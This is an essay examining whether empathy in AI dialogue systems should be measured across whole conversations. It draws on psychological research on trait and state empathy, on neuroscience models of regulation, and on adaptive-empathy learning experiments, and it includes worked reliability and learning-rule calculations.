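# Empathy as a process over a whole conversation: psychological accounts and the measurement of AI dialogue systems

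## The claim that empathy belongs to a conversation and not to a reply

Empathy, broadly, is understanding and sharing another person's feelings. Dialogue systems are programs that converse in ordinary language, and today they usually run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text. Computer scientists have long tried to measure how much empathy people find in these systems, and most of their tests score one reply at a time. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *EMPA* that empathy shows only in how a system adapts to a person over many exchanges, so a single reply is the wrong unit to measure. They base part of this argument on psychological accounts of empathy between people.

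An invented conversation illustrates the problem. A woman tells a dialogue system that her brother has asked her to speak at their mother's funeral and that she can't write a word. The system says it is sorry for her loss and that grief often takes our words away. She answers that it isn't quite grief, since she and her mother had not spoken for six years. The system thanks her for sharing something so personal and adds that complicated relationships bring complicated grief. She writes that she mostly feels relief, and that she dreads standing up there and pretending. The system tells her that relief is a natural part of grieving and that her mother would be proud of her for trying. She replies that her mother would not have been proud, and that this is the point. The system says she is clearly carrying a lot of pain and suggests that she begin with a favourite memory. She writes, "OK, thanks,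 I'll think of something," and the system praises her strength and assures her that the right words will come.

None of the five replies is unkind. At first the system lacks information about her, but by the end it has that information and still treats her as a grieving daughter who needs a eulogy. She may have wanted to hear that she could refuse, but none of the replies includes a question to find out.

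A turn is one of her messages together with the reply to it, so this conversation has five turns. The sequence of turns is the conversation's trajectory. Researchers also use "trajectory" for the sequence of user states they estimate from the turns. A user state is what the person feels, believes and needs at a given point. A policy is the rule, written down or learned in training, that a system uses to choose its next reply given the conversation so far. The system in the example seems to follow a simple policy of finding the saddest thing in the latest message and offering comfort for it. This produces a decent reply to her first message but fails from the second message on, because she is correcting the system's understanding of her and the policy doesn't account for corrections.

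### What empathy means

Edward Titchener brought the word *empathy* into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, and scholars have disagreed about its meaning ever since. *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems* (Concannon and Tomalin, 2023) surveys the disagreement. It quotes Daniel Batson, who describes empathic concern as a cluster of feelings that includes tenderness, sorrow and distress, and Mohammadreza Hojat, who defines empathy as mainly a matter of understanding. But according to *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* (Decety and Moriguchi, 2007), many psychologists agree that empathy involves at least feeling what another person feels, knowing what that person feels, and intending to respond with compassion.

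Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks and feels. Affective empathy is sharing the other's feeling, or being moved by it, while knowing that it is theirs. Concern is the intention to respond, which moves people to help. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, list it as a motivational facet alongside the other two. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, reports no significant correlation between how strongly people share others' feelings and how well they work out others' thoughts, and notes that people with psychopathy can work out others' thoughts normally while sharing less of their feelings. A single empathy score therefore averages over parts that can vary separately.

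Sympathy is sorrow or concern about someone's trouble, without feeling the trouble oneself. Singer treats sympathy and compassion as separate from empathy, whereas Suh and colleagues count concern as part of empathy. The distinction is still useful because every reply in the funeral conversation expresses sympathy, but none shows an understanding of what the woman feels.

Emotional contagion is catching a feeling without recognising that it came from someone else, as when a guest cheers up on walking into a happy party (*What is Sympathy?*). Emotion recognition is detecting what another person feels. *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale* places it among the basic cognitive processes of empathy, below the harder task of taking the other person's perspective. A program that labels the woman's third message "relief" has recognised an emotion but has not yet identified why relief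 makes the speech impossible to write.

Affective empathy is hard to require of a language model, since nobody has shown that one feels anything, and researchers on dialogue systems mostly avoid the problem. Concannon and Tomalin distinguish inherent empathy, a person's actual capacity, from perceived empathy, which a conversation partner or observer finds in the behaviour, and their scale measures perceived empathy. Suh and colleagues also consider it irrelevant to their scale whether the system has any inner counterpart to the user's feeling.

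### Scoring one reply at a time

*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known early test, along with EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of 24,850 conversations between paid online workers. One worker took one of 32 emotion labels, such as "afraid" or "proud", described a time they had felt that way, and then talked about it with a second worker who saw neither the label nor the description. The conversations averaged just over four messages. To test a model, the researchers gave it the conversation so far and had it supply the listener's next message. Raters then scored from 1 to 5 how well that message showed understanding of the speaker's feelings.

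Human listeners averaged 4.19 on this scale and the best model 4.03. For that model, a separate program had put a guess at the topic in front of each text. A version with a guess at the emotion instead scored 3.93. Each figure has an error of about 0.1, so the two versions are about level, and guessing the speaker's emotion made the replies seem no more empathic than guessing the topic.

Later tests often did not ask the model to write a reply. In *EQ-Bench*, Paech (2023) gave models written dialogues and asked them to predict how intensely the characters felt various emotions. In *EmoBench*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) objected that older datasets rewarded models for fixed associations, such as always linking "losing" to "sadness". They wrote 400 multiple-choice questions in which the obvious association could mislead. For example, losing an object may upset its owner or hardly matter,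 depending on what the object meant to them. Half the questions ask what a character feels and why, and half ask which action or response would work best in an emotional dilemma. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, scored below the average person. Other researchers have used a judge model, a language model that rates text according to written criteria, to do the scoring. Zhang and colleagues report that some models have since approached or passed the human reference scores on such fixed tests.

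Tests like EQ-Bench and EmoBench cover a part of cognitive empathy that a system could have while still producing the funeral conversation. A system could know that an estranged daughter may feel relieved and still not use that knowledge in its fourth reply. The reply ratings in EmpatheticDialogues come closer, but they are turn-level scores, which rate each reply without regard to what follows it. Zhang and colleagues complain that such scores reward surface matching of emotion and count stronger expression as better support. They also say the older tests judge replies in isolation. That criticism is only partly fair, because the models in EmpatheticDialogues did receive the earlier messages.

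### Three claims in one phrase

Zhang and colleagues propose instead to treat empathy as "a latent, trajectory-level behavioral property". They write that it shows in how a system's policy adapts to changes in the user's state, which the system can see only in part. Their test uses a simulated user, a language model playing a person with a written character and problem, and scores how far the conversation moves that person towards relief. The proposal conflates the claims that empathy is a process, that it is latent, and that it belongs to the whole conversation. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

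For instance, a process can take place within a single reply. Someone might read a long letter from a friend, form a view, find on rereading that it was wrong, and then write one good answer. A latent property, which nobody observes directly, need not involve a conversation either. An examiner can infer emotional intelligence from multiple-choice answers. And a researcher can describe a whole conversation without inferring a latent property, by counting how often a system asked a question over twenty turns.

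*The process claim* holds that empathy happens over time, as one person takes in another's state, responds, sees the effect and adjusts. Zhang and colleagues contrast this process with a fixed capability. The process claim would gain support if people's empathic responses changed with feedback during an encounter and got worse when the feedback stopped. The case for a stable capacity would be stronger if a person's score on one occasion predicted their behaviour on most others, whatever happened in between. Both could be true, because people exercise a capacity by going through a process.

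Records of real support conversations offer only limited evidence for this claim. *Empath* (2026) traces emotions through exchanges between volunteers at Crisis Text Line, a text-message helpline, and Black texters discussing grief. It finds persistent distress with gradual movement towards hope. These findings describe how the texters' feelings changed, which might have happened in the same way even if the volunteers had never varied their manner.

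*The latency claim* holds that nobody can observe empathy directly, so researchers must infer it from behaviour. "Latent" has more than one sense, and Zhang and colleagues apply it to the user's state as well as to empathy. In any of these senses, though, if a single hidden property underlies several visible signs, the signs should rise and fall together, and a score built from some of them should predict the others.

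Suh and colleagues collected 695 conversations between language models and 109 employees of a technology company, and had each employee rate the system on seven aspects of empathy afterwards. The seven ratings were highly correlated (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that reaches 1 when items agree perfectly, was 0.94), and the researchers suggest that one underlying construct may be responsible. But the same person gave all seven ratings in one sitting, and a general liking for the conversation would produce the same pattern. The underlying construct might then be the user's overall impression rather than a single property of the system.

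On a modest reading of the whole-conversation claim, a rater needs to see the earlier turns to judge a reply. Few would deny this. Anyone who had read the funeral conversation from the start would mark down "your mother would be proud", so it would be enough to score each reply with the earlier turns in view. Such scores seem feasible. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model the conversation up to each reply and reported agreement on a par with experts. On the bold reading, rating every reply this way would still miss something. Only the bold reading calls for a trajectory-level score, which is computed from the course of the whole conversation.

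Repetition is the clearest sign that good replies can make a poor conversation. Zhan and colleagues sorted what supporters do into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, asking a question or giving advice, and calculated the probability that a tactic used in one reply would appear again in the next. It was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for three language models. However, a standard measure of how similar consecutive replies are in meaning showed no difference between humans and models. Users were also somewhat less willing to return to a system that repeated itself more (a correlation of −0.29).

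The size of the gap between the models and humans is uncertain because the models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) are now old and the human conversations came from a different collection. Repeating a tactic can also be right when the person still needs the same thing. The measure compares each reply only with the one before it, so a rater who could see the previous reply could have noticed the repetition. The result therefore doesn't prove that empathy belongs to a conversation and not to a reply.

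A better argument for the bold reading is that later turns can change how an earlier reply should be judged. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores conversations this way. Each test conversation has five user messages and five replies, and a judge model reads the full transcript, checking separately for yielding to the user against the evidence and for failing to acknowledge what the user has shared. A sympathetic phrase does not count as acknowledgement if later replies ignore what the user disclosed. In the funeral conversation, the second reply thanks the user for sharing something so personal, which looks like acknowledgement, but the third shows that the system had missed what the user said. A rater who stopped at the second reply could not have known this, even after reading everything before it.

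Users' own ratings can test the bold reading, and the results so far are mixed. In Suh and colleagues' data, conversations in which the user marked at least one reply as poor scored about two thirds of a point lower overall on a five-point scale. The overall rating therefore seems to depend on single replies. But the users labelled the replies after the conversation had ended, so they judged them with hindsight. A cleaner study would have one group rate replies as they arrive and another rate finished conversations, then measure how well the first group's ratings predict the second's.

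Such a study would need turn ratings that people can agree on, and these may be hard to get. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, clinicians who labelled conversations turn by turn had an agreement score of 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their labels for the final turn of the same conversations reached 0.64. Because of the low turn-by-turn agreement, the researchers withdrew their analysis of decline over turns. Models also scored lower on tasks with several turns (0.685) than on tasks with one (0.742), but the researchers do not treat this as evidence of decline, since the longer tasks may be harder. The near-zero agreement casts doubt equally on turn-level scores and on any trajectory-level score that adds them up.

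If later turns can change the value of earlier ones, there also seems little reason to end the assessment when the conversation ends. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) argues for following emotional support across continued use, and for asking whether it sustains the person's own capacities as well as bringing relief. In the funeral example, our assessment of the conversation would change again if the woman came back a week later and said that she had stood up, recited a favourite memory and wished she had stayed at home.

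## Whether empathy is a stable capacity or a process

Psychologists distinguish trait empathy, a person's lasting tendency to empathise, from state empathy, the empathy a person shows or reports on a particular occasion. Zhang and colleagues cite accounts of emotional intelligence when they call empathy a process "rather than a fixed capability". But much psychological research studies empathy as a trait, and they draw on that work too. They refer to the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, the best-known trait questionnaire, when they divide a simulated user's needs into cognitive, affective and proactive ones.

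### The case for a stable trait

Davis (1980) introduced the index in *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy* because older questionnaires combined answers about understanding and feeling into a single score. He began with more than 50 statements and kept 28 after two rounds of testing. People rate each one from 0 ("does not describe me well") to 4. Seven statements measure perspective-taking, the habit of imagining how things look to someone else. Seven measure empathic concern, or warmth towards people in trouble ("I would describe myself as a pretty soft-hearted person"). The rest measure personal distress, one's own unease at other people's suffering, and fantasy, the tendency to identify with fictional characters. Researchers often cite Davis's 1983 follow-up article as the source for the index.

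Davis gave the final version to 1,161 students. Answers within each scale agreed fairly well (alphas of 0.70 to 0.78), but the scales correlated only weakly with one another. The correlation was about 0.3 between perspective-taking and empathic concern, and close to zero between empathic concern and personal distress. A person can therefore score high on one scale and low on another, so "trait empathy" refers to several traits.

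The evidence of stability comes from another 109 students, who filled in the index twice, 60 to 75 days apart. Their first and second scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.81, so people largely kept their places relative to one another. Perspective-taking, the scale closest to cognitive empathy, was the least stable, at 0.61 for men and 0.62 for women. *Testing the Psychometric Properties of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI) in Chile* reports the same four scales and adequate retest stability among 435 students there.

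In 2011, Renate Reniers and colleagues published a later instrument, the Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy (QCAE), which has 31 statements and gives separate totals for cognitive and affective empathy. Murphy (2019) complains in *The Varieties of Self-Reported Empathic Tendencies* that no single questionnaire of this kind separately measures more than one or two narrow aspects of emotional empathy.

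With repeated measurements, researchers can also calculate an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between people rather than within them. A value near 1 means people differ from one another but each person stays about the same over time, and a value near 0 means everyone fluctuates around much the same level. In *Spotlight on Maternal Perceptions of Child Behavior*, a diary study of mothers, nearly all the variance in anger ratings was from day to day. Empathy ratings can be much steadier. *Change in empathic disequilibrium across childhood and associations with socioemotional difficulties* gives intraclass correlations of 0.74 for children's overall empathy, 0.68 for cognitive empathy and 0.64 for emotional empathy.

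All these figures measure the stability of ratings. A student who thinks of herself as soft-hearted will probably still think so ten weeks later, whatever she has done in between.

### Self-reports and performance

If the questionnaires measured a capacity, people with high scores should do better on tasks that require it, such as recognising emotions or inferring what someone is thinking. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, tested this by combining 85 studies with 14,327 participants. Self-reported cognitive empathy explained about 1 per cent of the variance in task performance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. Self-reported affective empathy predicted performance about as well, although there is less reason to expect it to. The results were similar for children and adults, and for clinical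 and other samples.

Measurement error weakens any correlation, but it can't explain one this low. Even if 30 per cent of the variance in the questionnaire scores and half the variance in the task scores were noise, the correlation without that noise would be only about 0.17. Each set of scores would then account for about 3 per cent of the variance in the other.

The average does not seem to hide stronger links between particular scales and particular tasks. *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition* (Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2022) found little sign of an association between any scale and any task in three studies with 2,376 people in all. The studies separately measured perspective-taking, the tendency to catch positive emotions and the tendency to catch negative ones, and used tasks that ranged from recognising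 emotions to following another person's thoughts and feelings. How easily people recognised their own emotions predicted their performance better than how empathic they said they were.

Sunahara and colleagues suggest that people who describe themselves in general terms draw on beliefs about themselves rather than memories of particular occasions. Eckerd College, where Davis worked, describes the perspective-taking scale on its page *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* as a measure of a "reported tendency", which is different from an ability. A person may try hard to see other people's point of view and be bad at it, or be good at it but seldom try.

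The meta-analysis is a strong reason not to use questionnaires to measure ability, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a stable ability exists, because people could differ lastingly in how well they read others without knowing how they compare. Questionnaires are little use for dialogue systems in any case. Suh and colleagues point out that nobody can meaningfully interview a system about its trait empathy, so any stable capacity has to show in its behaviour.

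### Empathy from one hour to the next

Diary studies and experience sampling, in which an app prompts people to report on what has just happened, measure state empathy more directly. In *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, Depow, Francis and Inzlicht (2021) prompted 246 American adults seven times a day for a week, asking whether they had had an opportunity to empathise in the past 15 minutes. People reported an opportunity in 19 per cent of the 7,343 surveys collected, and in 88 per cent of those cases they said they had felt empathy. They empathised somewhat more with people close to them (a correlation of 0.16) and with more positive emotions (0.21). Their trait scores did not predict how often they reported helping anyone.

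Depow and Inzlicht (2025), in *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life*, used the same surveys to test how much of the moment-to-moment variation the trait measures could explain. Together, the measures explained 3 per cent of the variance in sharing an emotion, 4 per cent in perspective-taking and 7 per cent in compassion. They explained the most, 15 per cent, in how confident people felt in their empathy and how easy they found it.

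The features of the situation that Depow and Inzlicht measured did not explain much either, so these percentages are weaker evidence for the process view than they seem. Whether the other person's emotion was positive or negative accounted for 4 per cent of the variance in emotion sharing and less than 1 per cent in perspective-taking. Only personal distress depended heavily on it (27 per cent). Most of the variation in empathy itself remains unexplained and could come from unmeasured features of the situation, changes within the person or careless answers on a phone. The trait percentages also understate the lasting differences between people, because a questionnaire measures them imperfectly.

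Depow and Inzlicht compare their results with research on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. A single report of behaviour typically correlates with the matching Big Five trait at 0.21 to 0.37. Trait empathic concern and momentary compassion correlated at 0.37, so empathy seems as trait-like as personality when there is someone to empathise with. I would not rely on this comparison, and they advise caution too, because the statistical methods differ. If all the trait measures together explain 7 per cent of the variance in single reports of compassion, their combined correlation with those reports is only about 0.26, so the 0.37 must be on a scale that gives higher values. When Depow and Inzlicht averaged each person's reports over the week, the correlations for empathy were 0.20 to 0.31, compared with 0.38 to 0.53 for the Big Five.

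In *Day-to-day variability in empathy as a function of daily events and mood* (Nezlek, Feist and colleagues, 2001), 103 people reported on their empathy, mood and experiences twice a week for up to ten weeks. Daily empathy rose with the impact of social events, good or bad, and with both positive and negative mood. It did not vary with achievement-related events. At least some of the variation in state empathy is therefore a response to what happens between people, since random error would not produce this pattern.

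### From variation to process

Depow and Inzlicht conclude that empathy may be better understood as a dynamic process than as a purely dispositional tendency. Zhang and colleagues put the contrast more firmly. Neither paper sets out every step from variation to process, but the argument needs something like this:

1. People's empathic responses vary with context.
2. A stable capacity would produce the same responses in every context.
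3. So empathy is not a stable capacity.
4. If empathy is not a stable capacity, it is a process.
5. So empathy is a process.

The starting observation is sound. Besides the diary studies, *Moving beyond the lab* (Troncoso, Soto and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which setting and group membership changed people's responses. Medical professionals, for example, responded differently to pictures of someone in pain depending on whether the scene was a hospital or a home. But Troncoso and colleagues also criticize most such experiments for showing pictures or films to people who have nobody to respond to. The experiments therefore show that context matters, but provide almost no evidence on whether feedback does.

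A stable capacity does not have to produce constant behaviour. A good nurse may sit quietly with a frightened child and then trade insults with an old man who hates fuss. Someone who scored her on gentleness would call her inconsistent, though she used the same skill in both visits. In the funeral conversation, by contrast, the problem was the system's consistency.

A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in certain ways in certain circumstances, so the responses can differ while the disposition stays the same. Depow and Inzlicht describe a statistical version of this idea from personality psychology, in which a trait is the whole distribution of a person's states. An extravert is outgoing more often than an introvert, but not at every moment. Researchers who treat empathy as a trait have not generally claimed that it is constant. Iacono, Ellenbogen and colleagues (2015), in *Inhibition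 of Personally-Relevant Angry Faces Moderates the Effect of Empathy*, accept both that empathy probably varies with mood and that psychologists consider it relatively stable across time and contexts.

Evidence against a general disposition would have to show that people's ranking in empathy changes with the situation. For example, Ann might empathise more than Ben with happy friends but less than Ben with sad ones. Depow and Inzlicht tested something close to this by asking whether the link between trait and state empathy depended on the emotion that people encountered. Allowing for that dependence did not improve their models. The situation raised or lowered people's empathy, but the trait measures predicted it about equally well whichever emotion people encountered. However, their criterion for comparing models penalises complexity, and they note that a more lenient one would sometimes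 have favoured including the dependence.

The assumption of constancy is even less plausible for language models. A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while it talks to someone. Its policy is then fixed too, and its replies change because the conversation has changed. In such a system, a single unchanging policy produces the "policy adaptation" that Zhang and colleagues describe. Their standard score for comparing models also requires stable differences between them, since a ranking would be worthless if a model's empathy didn't carry over from one set of conversations to the next.

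The step from "not a stable capacity" to "a process" fails too, since empathy could be both.

### How much variation sampling can explain

Even when behaviour varies a great deal, a researcher may be able to measure it reliably just by observing more of it. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed, gives researchers a way to work out how many observations they need. It splits the variance in a set of scores into its sources, then calculates how reliable an average over more observations would be.

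Suppose several models each talk to the same users, and raters score every reply. In this invented example, lasting differences between the models contribute a variance of 4. The match between model and user contributes 8, because one model does better with people who want advice and another with people who want a listener. The residual, meaning everything else that makes one reply score higher than another, contributes 24. A large contribution from the match is realistic, because Suh and colleagues found that users' judgements of empathy were highly individual.

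Reliability here is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between them. With *u* users and *t* turns per user, it is

reliability = 4 / (4 + 8/*u* + 24/(*u* × *t*))

One turn with one user gives 4/36, or 0.11. A ranking of models would then be mostly luck, and a second test with another user would probably produce a different one. Ten users with six turns each give 4/(4 + 0.8 + 0.4), or 0.77. The differences between the models are the same in both tests, but the larger sample averages out most of the variation that hid them. A researcher who ran only the smaller test might wrongly conclude that empathy depends on context so much that it makes no sense to call one model more empathic than another.

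So variation alone does not call for a new concept of empathy. It does not even call for long conversations, as other ways of dividing up 60 replies show:

| Users | Turns with each user | Replies scored | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 0.77 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0.88 |

A single conversation is a poor way to compare models because it can't average out how well each model suits that one user. Its reliability can't exceed 4/12, or 0.33, however long it runs. Testing with sixty users for one turn each gives more reliable scores than testing with ten users for six turns each. If unreliable scores were the only problem with single-turn tests, the solution would be to run more of them with more people.

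### Evidence that order and feedback matter

In the formula, the turns with a user are interchangeable, so shuffling the six scores in a conversation changes neither the average nor the reliability. Someone who holds that empathy is a process has to show that ignoring the order loses information about empathy.

One sign that empathy is a process would be that models differ in how their scores change over a conversation, as well as in their average. For example, two models could both average 60 out of 100, with one rising from 40 to 80 as it learns about the user and the other falling from 80 to 40 as it repeats itself. If the same patterns appeared with new users, the order of the scores would provide information missing from the average. Researchers would also need to check whether the order affects users. They could compare how understood people felt after conversations whose replies had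 earned the same scores in a different order.

A rise in scores would not by itself show that the system was using feedback, since users tend to reveal more as a conversation goes on and later replies may be easier to write. Researchers could test this by giving a system the same facts about a user in two conditions, with the user's actual reactions to its replies in one and reactions unrelated to its replies in the other. If its later replies were better only with the actual reactions, the difference would be due to feedback. Experiments on adaptive empathy, in which people learn from someone's reactions which responses help, are the closest to this design.

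In a diary study, Depow and colleagues tested whether empathy in one survey made people more likely to empathise at the next opportunity and found no effect. But the surveys were about 90 minutes apart and often concerned different people, so they could have missed a strong effect of feedback within a single conversation.

Even if order and feedback turn out to matter, stable capacities will still be relevant. A model that improved with feedback from one user after another would have a stable capacity to learn from users, and a test of that capacity would have to be reliable, like any other test. Measuring improvement reliably takes more data than measuring an average. With six turns, and assuming a straight-line trend and independent errors, the error variance of the estimated rise from first reply to last is more than eight times that of the average score.

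## What social neuroscience says about regulation and feedback

Zhang and colleagues write that psychological accounts describe empathy as unfolding "through context, interaction, and feedback", citing only Decety and Lamm's *Human Empathy Through the Lens of Social Neuroscience* (2006), a review of behavioural and brain-imaging research on how people share and understand one another's feelings. The review describes a process that includes feedback, but the whole process takes place inside one person. Later experiments on feedback between two people support the statement better than the review does.

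### Decety and Lamm's model

A man who sees his sister shut her finger in a car door might wince before he has thought about it. Decety and Lamm call this emotion sharing. Seeing someone in pain largely automatically activates part of the brain system that processes the observer's own pain. Psychologists call such processing bottom-up because it starts from sensory input.

A wince could also be emotional contagion, so the model includes a distinction between self and other. The man has to register that the finger is hers. If he loses track of this, he is likely to become upset on his own account and focus on his own unease instead of his sister. Davis's questionnaire measures this tendency as personal distress. Decety and Lamm link the distinction to the area where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet, which also helps people tell their own actions from other people's.

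Perspective taking requires more deliberate effort. The sister is a cellist with a concert that evening, and if the man imagines the accident from her side, he will realise that the concert worries her more than the throbbing. To do this he has to hold back his own point of view, since he doesn't play an instrument and would otherwise think only about the bruise.

Executive control is the general capacity to direct attention, restrain impulses and pursue a goal, and it depends heavily on the front of the brain. Here it lets the man calm himself enough to fetch some ice. It can also strengthen a feeling, as when someone makes an effort to concentrate on a stranger's story. Decety and Lamm call this regulation top-down because goals and knowledge shape the feeling.

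These processes interact and need not occur in this order. The feedback loop in Decety and Lamm's diagram of the model connects executive control with emotion sharing. The man's alarm prompts him to calm down, and his calmer state affects how much more control he needs. The loop is entirely inside him. If his sister pushes the ice away, he perceives something new and the same processes start again, but the model does not describe how he would learn from her reaction that ice was a bad idea.

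### What the pain studies show

Much of the review's evidence comes from studies of people observing someone else's pain. In one, published by Tania Singer and colleagues in 2004, 16 women each lay in a brain scanner with their partner beside them. Electrodes could give either partner a weak or a painful shock, and a coloured signal showed the woman who would receive a shock and how strong it would be. When she received the painful shock, activity rose in regions that register where in the body the pain is, and in the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which have more to do with how unpleasant it is. When her partner received it, the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate responded again, but the regions that locate pain in the body did not.

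The overlap suggests that knowing about another person's pain engages some of the same neural processes as feeling one's own, but it doesn't show that the women felt pain. Both overlapping regions also respond in many tasks that involve no pain, so their activity might only be a response to something important happening. A scanner also averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point, so two experiences could activate the same point through different cells. Women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires showed stronger responses to their partners' pain, which suggests the activity has some connection to empathy, but correlations among 16 people are unreliable.

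The review also describes an experiment on the control of empathy, which Lamm, Batson and Decety published in full in 2007. They showed people videos of patients' faces during a painful medical treatment. They asked viewers to imagine either how the patient felt or being in the patient's place, and told them whether the treatment had worked. Imagining oneself in the patient's place produced more personal distress, while concentrating on the patient's feelings produced more concern. Knowing whether the treatment had worked also changed viewers' responses, even though the pain on the screen was equally real either way. An observer's knowledge and point of view can therefore change the kind of empathic response as well as its strength.

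In both experiments the observers could do nothing for the person in pain, a limitation that Troncoso and colleagues criticise. The experiments support a model of how one person's response arises and how that person regulates it, but not a model of feedback between two people.

### How far the citation supports the claim

Of the three things Zhang and colleagues name, context has the best support in the review, because the video experiment shows that the same expression of pain can produce different responses. They could have found more evidence in *Role of external factors in affect sharing and their neural bases* (Gamble, 2024), which reviews research, mostly brain imaging, on how outside circumstances change the sharing of feelings.

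The support for interaction is weaker. Decety and Lamm say that knowing what someone else feels plays a fundamental role in interpersonal interactions, but this is a reason to study empathy, not a finding about how it works. The interactions in their model are between neural systems, and the feedback is between control and emotion sharing, whereas Zhang and colleagues need feedback between a supporter and the person being supported.

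Decety and Lamm's review defines empathy in its first sentence as "the ability to experience and understand what others feel" without confusing oneself with them, and it also describes the processes by which people exercise that ability. The contrast with "a fixed capability" therefore has no basis in the review. Zhang and colleagues introduce the review as an account of emotional intelligence, which it is not. It supports the process claim only in the sense that an empathic response has several interacting parts and requires regulation. It does not support the claim that empathy belongs to a whole conversation, since everything in the model could happen while someone reads a single message.

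Zhang and colleagues cite the review again when they divide empathy into components, and there it fits well. Their reference list also includes a better source for feedback, an experiment on adaptive empathy described below. They cite it instead for the statement that users' hidden states drive conversations about psychological support. They support that statement with two other sources: Jamil Zaki's theory of empathy as motivated, which is mainly about the empathiser's reasons for engaging or not, and a preprint that they list as withdrawn. Moving the citation of the experiment to the sentence about feedback would fix much of the problem.

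### Reasons to empathise and reasons not to

*Empathy: A Motivated Account* (Zaki, 2014) addresses an apparent conflict in the evidence. People often catch one another's feelings without intending to, yet their empathy also depends heavily on who is suffering and in what circumstances. To explain this, Zaki proposes that people have motives both to approach and to avoid other people's emotions. They may avoid empathy because it hurts, could take their time or money, or would get in the way of competing. They may seek it because sharing someone's good mood is pleasant, because it brings them closer to others, or because they want to look kind.

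People can act on these motives before they feel anything. Someone who doesn't want to pity a beggar can cross the road, which Zaki counts as choosing the situation. Someone who doesn't cross can look at a phone or decide that the beggar is probably a fraud. Decety and Lamm's executive control mostly works on a feeling that has already begun, whereas Zaki's theory extends regulation to the earlier choice of whether to have the encounter.

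The diary research by Depow and colleagues fits this theory reasonably well. Their participants empathised more with people they were close to and with positive emotions, as one would expect if people want company and want to avoid suffering. Other explanations are possible, for instance that a friend's emotions are easier to read.

Because motives affect empathy, a change in someone's empathy over a conversation is not in itself evidence that the other person's reactions caused it. A helpline volunteer's replies might become shorter and cooler over an hour because she has noticed that the caller dislikes fuss, in which case the change is a response to feedback and probably an improvement. But she might also be tired and protecting herself from a painful story. The transcript could look much the same in both cases.

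### Learning which responses help

*Adaptive Empathy* (Shamay-Tsoory and Hertz, 2022) criticizes researchers for usually studying empathy in isolation from the person in distress, and proposes studying both that person and the empathizer. It defines adaptive empathy as the ability to adapt one's empathic responses using feedback, and treats this ability as a central part of empathic skill.

Their framework uses a distinction between no-feedback, model-free and model-based learning from computational research, where researchers write explicit rules for learning and compare them with what people do. In the conversation with the woman who has to speak at her mother's funeral, a supporter who used no feedback would start with a general idea of what helps the bereaved and keep to it. The system came close to this, because it reworded its comfort each time but never tried anything else.

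A model-free learner keeps a running estimate of how well each kind of response works and updates it after each result. If comfort fails, the estimate for comfort falls, and the learner eventually tries asking a question. It needs no information about why comfort failed. A model-based learner uses a model of the situation to predict what each response would do, including responses it has never tried. After hearing that the woman and her mother had not spoken for six years, it could predict that a favourite memory would be hard to find and avoid suggesting one.

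The simplest model-free rule, which psychologists know as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, fits on one line:

new V = V + α(outcome − V)

V is the estimated value of a response, here the chance that it will bring relief. The outcome is 1 if the person feels better and 0 if not. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the estimate.

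A learner with α = 0.3 who has no idea whether comfort works starts at V = 0.5. The first attempt brings relief, and V rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65. The next attempt fails, and V falls to 0.65 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.65) = 0.455. The failure moved the estimate further than the success because the learner now expected relief and was more surprised not to get it.

A higher learning rate (α) helps the learner adjust sooner when a person's needs change, but also makes it overreact to chance. With α = 0.3, the latest outcome makes up 30 per cent of the estimate, the one before it 21 per cent and the one before that about 15 per cent. If comfort really works 80 per cent of the time, the estimate will fluctuate around 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.17. With α = 0.1, the standard deviation would be only 0.09, but the learner would take about three times as long to adjust to a change. In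 a ten-turn conversation, a slow learner may still be comforting someone who stopped wanting comfort at the fourth turn.

The rule only estimates values. A learner also needs a way to choose between responses, such as usually taking the one with the highest value and occasionally trying another. It also has to know which responses count as the same, since "I'm so sorry" and "that sounds exhausting" may both be comfort even though their wording doesn't show this.

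### Testing adaptive empathy

Kozakevich Arbel, Shamay-Tsoory and Hertz (2021), in an earlier paper also called *Adaptive Empathy*, tested whether people learn in this way. They recruited 199 people online and analysed data from 163. In the main condition, participants saw a photograph of someone with a sad face and a line about the cause, such as "Ben and his girlfriend broke up". Each time, they chose to offer either a distraction, such as suggesting a camping trip on the beach, or a reappraisal, a new way of looking at the trouble, such as saying that the girlfriend may just have needed some time to herself. After each choice, the face either turned happy or stayed sad.

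Each participant went through 20 such troubles with the same pictured person. Unknown to the participants, one strategy relieved that person with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Reappraisal was the better strategy for 86 participants and distraction for 77. Accuracy was the share of trials on which a participant chose the better strategy, whether or not it worked that time.

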